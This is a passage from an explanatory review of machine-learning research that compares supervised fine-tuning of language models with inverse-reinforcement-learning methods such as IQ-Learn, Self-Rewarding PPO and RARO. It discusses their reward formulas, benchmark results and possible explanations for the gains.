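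$$-\ln\pi(a_t\mid s_t) \;+\; \lambda\,\big[\,V(s_t)+\ln\pi(a_t\mid s_t)-\gamma V(s_{t+1})\,\big]^2 .$$

The term in brackets is the inferred reward, so λ sets the strength of a penalty on large rewards. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary SFT. The penalty makes each token's probability depend on the value of the text that follows, although the method still trains only on recorded answers.

They compared this version of IQ-Learn with SFT on T5 models of 250 million to 3 billion parameters and on a PaLM 2 model. The tasks were summarizing news articles and online posts, grade-school math, and English-to-German translation. IQ-Learn improved task scores slightly and produced more varied answers. On the smallest sets of news summaries, SFT models got worse as training continued, while IQ-Learn models did not. GAIL was less practical because on T5 it had to start from a model that had already gone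 through SFT, and on PaLM 2 it was very hard to keep stable.

The main IQ-Learn results used no text generated during training, so practice at generating text can't explain them. Regularization might explain them, as it explained ValueDICE's apparent advantage over BC. Wulfmeier and colleagues gave SFT a bonus for randomness, which worked less well than IQ-Learn, but this is only one possible regularizer. When they trained IQ-Learn partly on the model's own answers, variety increased considerably, but accuracy on the math problems barely changed. Generating the answers was also slow. For the largest T5 model, an IQ-Learn update took about 1.4 seconds and generating a batch took another 1.8, compared with 1.0 for an SFT update.

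They also checked whether the inferred rewards reflected quality. When training included some of the model's own answers, the correlation between an answer's total reward and its quality score was up to 0.65 for summaries, 0.43 for translations and 0.17 for math. For rewards computed the same way from an SFT model, the correlation was between −0.05 and 0.04. This near-zero correlation counts against the idea that SFT already contains a useful reward, but it is consistent with SFT leaving the values V arbitrary.

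### Training on a reward read off the model

Li and colleagues avoid these values by using the token log-probabilities as the reward. This reward differs from r only by potential shaping, so it favors the same policies. But every log-probability is zero or negative, so their sum favors short answers. Ten tokens with probability 0.8 each total −2.2, while 100 tokens with probability 0.95 each total −5.1, even though the model is more certain of each token in the longer answer.

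They therefore subtract the log-probability that the model gave the token halfway through SFT:

$$\hat r(s,a)=\ln\pi_{\text{SFT}}(a\mid s)-\ln\pi_{\text{half}}(a\mid s).$$

A token gets a reward of 0.69 if its probability doubled in the second half of training and −0.69 if its probability halved. In one example, Li and colleagues changed a correct overtime calculation to multiply by 2.2 instead of 1.2. The reward dropped at the wrong digit and changed little for most other tokens.

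In the second stage, the SFT model generates answers and is trained to make tokens more likely when the rewards from that point on are high. Li and colleagues tested this on four pretrained models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Both stages used the same 100,000 prompts from Open-Orca, a dataset in which larger language models wrote the demonstrations. GPT-4o compared each new model's answers with the SFT model's. The table shows win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, where 50% means no improvement over SFT.

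| Pretrained model | SPIN | GSIL | Same reward, paid at the end | Reward for each token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 53.3% | 56.7% | 60.3% | 62.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 51.4% | 53.3% | 54.6% | 55.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 55.0% | 54.8% | 49.8% | 60.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 54.7% | 57.1% | 58.0% | 58.9% |

SPIN and GSIL are rival methods that also train on the demonstrations and the model's own answers. SPIN teaches the model to prefer the demonstration to its own answer. On two other sets of prompts, the token-level reward won 57% to 67% of comparisons. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations from 1 to 10, it scored 0.2 to 0.5 points higher than SFT.

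Without the subtraction, using plain log-probabilities as the reward, win rates fell to between 40% and 51%, so the second stage mostly made the models worse. The proof that SFT is a form of IRL therefore doesn't explain the improvement by itself. Li and colleagues' guarantee doesn't explain it either. Under that guarantee, a gain of m in the proxy reward is a true gain of at least m − 2Hε, where H is the answer's length in tokens and ε is the largest reward error for any token. For a 500-token answer with an ε of 0.01, the proxy gain must exceed 10 points to guarantee any true improvement.

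### What the difference between two models rewards

A short calculation suggests what the subtraction does. Suppose the second stage penalizes departures from the SFT model with weight β. By the standard formula for such problems, which Zeng and colleagues give, the best policy over whole answers y is then

$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

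where π_ref is the earlier model. This exaggerates whatever changed between the two models. If SFT raised the probability of one answer from 10% to 20% and lowered the only alternative from 90% to 80%, then with β = 0.5 the second stage would raise the first answer to 56%. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 would do the opposite and cut it to 6%.

Exaggerating the changes SFT made can help if they moved the model in the right direction but not far enough. The demonstrations supply the direction, and the earlier model shows where the movement started, which SFT by itself doesn't use. Exaggeration can also do harm, since it amplifies accidental changes as readily as useful ones. A good baseline would combine the two models' token probabilities in the same way during text generation, which approximates the formula without reinforcement learning. If that worked as well, there would be little reason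 to attribute the gain to inferring a reward.

*Self-Rewarding PPO* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) uses the pretrained model as the reference, so its reward covers everything that SFT changed. They give the reward once, at the end of each answer, and optimize it with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. They ran SFT on the 326,000 demonstrations in TULU-v2-mix. The second stage used only the prompts from another dataset, UltraFeedback. The table shows the results for Mistral-7B.

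| Method | Following instructions (IFEval) | School math (GSM8K) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) | Conversation (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, 2 passes through the data | 42.5% | 46.5% | 23.9% | 9.0% |
| SFT, 6 passes | 39.2% | 29.0% | 16.7% | 9.8% |
| SPIN | 45.1% | 43.0% | 19.9% | 5.8% |
| Self-Rewarding PPO | 47.6% | 46.9% | 24.3% | 12.5% |

The longer SFT run, a control for extra training, didn't match the gains from Self-Rewarding PPO and lowered Mistral's overall performance. Results were more mixed on LLAMA3-8B. Instruction following rose from 28% to 35% with longer SFT and to 41% with Self-Rewarding PPO, so extra training alone achieved about half of the improvement. Self-Rewarding PPO also lowered that model's score on the science questions from 26% to 18%.

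Some of the improvement in conversation comes from longer answers. The AlpacaEval column corrects for automated judges' preference for these. Without this correction, Mistral's win rate nearly tripled, from 4.6% to 13.2%. In another test, Zhang and colleagues expanded the SFT data with 9,000 GPT-4 answers to UltraFeedback prompts. The second stage then raised both models' uncorrected win rates by 5 to 9 points but slightly lowered the corrected ones.

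Zhang and colleagues had also tried giving the reward token by token, and the answers kept getting longer. On text that the SFT model generates, the average reward per token equals the divergence between the two models, which is never negative, so longer answers tend to get more reward. But without discounting, the token rewards add up to the reward for the whole answer. Giving the reward at the end therefore can't have changed which answers score best, so it must have helped by changing how PPO learns. Li and colleagues found the token-level version better with their half-trained reference, so neither choice seems reliable in general.

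Zhang and colleagues' experiment is less controlled than Li and colleagues' because the new prompts, though they contain no answers, determine what the model practices. Someone with many prompts and few demonstrations may see the ability to use these prompts as an advantage of the method, since plain SFT can't use a prompt without an answer.

### If the information isn't new, why does a second stage help?

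A reward computed from demonstrations can't contain more information about the demonstrator than the demonstrations do. Generating answers and scoring them with that reward adds none. So it is puzzling that computing a reward and then training on it should beat fine-tuning directly on the same demonstrations.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that fitting a reward and then optimizing it gives the same policy as fitting the policy directly, if the reward and policy classes match and the optimization is exact. Their proof is for human preferences between pairs of answers. For demonstrations, they show that a simplified SPIN, with a linear loss, makes the same average updates as SFT. It adds a term computed from the model's own answers, but this term averages to zero because the probabilities of all answers sum to one.

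Their proposed solution is that judging can be easier to learn than generating. Judging a route through a maze only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while generating one requires knowing the right direction in every square. A learner may therefore need fewer examples to learn to judge, and can then use reinforcement learning to find the policy. This limits the search to policies that are optimal for some simple reward, much as in the earlier example with five reward features and 1,000 states.

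In language models, however, the judge and the generator are usually networks of the same size, so neither class of functions is formally smaller. Swamy and colleagues rely on the observation that large networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple functions, even when they could represent complicated ones.

They tested this against other explanations by training Pythia language models to summarize Reddit posts. One model learned directly from preferences. The other learned from the best and worst of 25 summaries it wrote for each post, as ranked by a reward model trained on the same preferences. Both used the same starting model and training algorithm, and the two-stage version did better. Because these tests used preferences, the gains are not evidence for IRL from demonstrations, but they help show what might cause a two-stage gain.

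When the model was trained on its own outputs, the labels came from a reward fitted to the old data, so they contained no new judgments. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for the second stage barely improved the result, which counts against the idea that extra samples make the best policy easier to find. Wulfmeier and colleagues' small gains from generated text also count against it.

The gap remained even though both versions had the same penalty for moving away from their starting model, so a difference in regularization is unlikely to explain it. Such a difference could still explain the gap between IQ-Learn and SFT, because IQ-Learn adds a penalty that SFT lacks.

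The gap also remained when both versions took the same number of training steps. A second pass of direct training helped less than a pass with the reward model. Generating and ranking 25 summaries per post still takes a lot of extra computation, but direct training has no obvious way to use that computation.

Several results fit the idea that judging is easier than generating. A reward model much smaller than the summarizer picked the best of several summaries about as well as a large reward model did. Reward models that scored whole summaries also predicted held-out preferences better than models whose scores had to be sums of token log-probabilities.

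Swamy and colleagues then looked for tasks on which the advantage should disappear. With two-word summaries, where writing is hardly more complicated than judging, the second stage added at most about 1 percentage point. It added nothing when they scored summaries by their word overlap with a hidden reference summary. Judging by that measure requires knowing the reference, and anyone who knows it can write it down. Both are good tests because their results could have contradicted the hypothesis, but the two-word test is less decisive because shortening the answers would also shrink any advantage that grows with length for another reason.

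This explanation doesn't fit *Beyond Imitation* or *Self-Rewarding PPO* very well. Both build their rewards from token log-probabilities, and Swamy and colleagues argue that learning such a reward is as hard as learning the policy, because it is the policy in another form. Those gains seem more likely to come from exaggerating the changes that SFT made. A fairer test of whether judging is easier would use a separate judge trained on demonstrations.

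### Learning to reason from finished answers

In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025; published at a 2026 conference) train such a judge with a method called RARO. The training data consists of questions and expert answers, without the expert's reasoning. The model writes its own reasoning and then an answer. The judge compares this answer with the expert's, without labels, and must pick the expert's or call a tie. It earns 1 point for a correct pick, and the answering model earns 1 point if the judge picks its answer. Both earn part of a point for a tie.

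Allowing ties stabilizes training, because a forced choice between two equally good answers would reward the model at random. If the judge receives a reward of 0.55 for declaring a tie, one of the values that Cai and colleagues tried, it should choose an answer only when it is more than 55% sure. A single language model both answers and judges, and its training as a judge includes old answers so that it doesn't forget how to recognize earlier mistakes.

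The experiments used Qwen2.5 models on three tasks: combining four numbers to make 24 (Countdown), solving general math problems (DeepMath), and writing poems. For poems, the table shows how often GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the expert's.

| Task and model size | SFT | Likelihood reward | RARO | Training with a checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | 40.7% | 2.2% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
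| DeepMath, 1.5 billion | 35.7% | 37.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 42.3% | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poems, 7 billion | 5.9% | 3.9% | 25.0% | – |

The last column shows results from reinforcement learning with an automatic checker and is included only for reference. RARO, which doesn't use a checker, beat SFT on every task.

Part of this gain comes from reasoning, which SFT on bare answers doesn't teach. On Countdown, SFT stayed at 41% regardless of the token limit, while RARO scored 33% with a limit of 256 tokens and 61% with 4,096. The likelihood reward is therefore a better comparison than SFT, because it also trains the model to reason. It rewards reasoning that makes the expert's answer more probable, without using a learned judge. RARO beat it by 4 to 8 points on DeepMath and by far more on Countdown, where the untrained model's reasoning may have been too poor to give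 a useful signal.

The pattern also loosely fits the idea that judging an answer is easier than producing one. Countdown solutions are quick to check, and on that task RARO scored only 3.3 points below training with a checker. Checking a DeepMath answer often means solving the problem, and the gap with a model of the same size was almost 10 points. But the judge is always given the expert's answer during training. When a math answer matches the expert's, there is little basis for choosing either one, so the tie option can work somewhat like an answer key.

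RARO also needs all of its parts. On DeepMath with the small model, accuracy fell from 41.3% to 35.9% when the judge couldn't reason before choosing, to 35.4% without the old answers, and to 36.9% when the judge saw one answer at a time. The first two results are about the same as SFT. Each figure has a standard error of about 2 points. Cai and colleagues leave tests on much larger models to future work.

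A judge trained to identify the expert's answer could learn to recognize the expert's style instead of the answer's quality. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a way to discourage this. The judge's positive examples are reasoning that reaches the demonstrator's answer, including the model's own. Its negative examples are reasoning that reaches a different answer and expert reasoning with deliberately inserted errors. Both groups contain text in the expert's style and the model's, so style alone can't separate them. Matching answers is close to an automatic check, however, so the method suits tasks with a single short answer better than essays or poems.

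Unlike GAIL's final discriminator, RARO's judge remains useful after training. Cai and colleagues had the small model write 16 answers to each DeepMath problem and let the judge pick a winner in a knockout tournament, which raised accuracy from 41% to 54%. An SFT model has no judge, but it could take a majority vote among 16 answers, so a fair comparison would include majority voting.

Of these tasks, Cai and colleagues compared the model directly with its demonstrators only on poetry. RARO's poems beat the expert's about four times as often as SFT's did, but still lost most of the comparisons.
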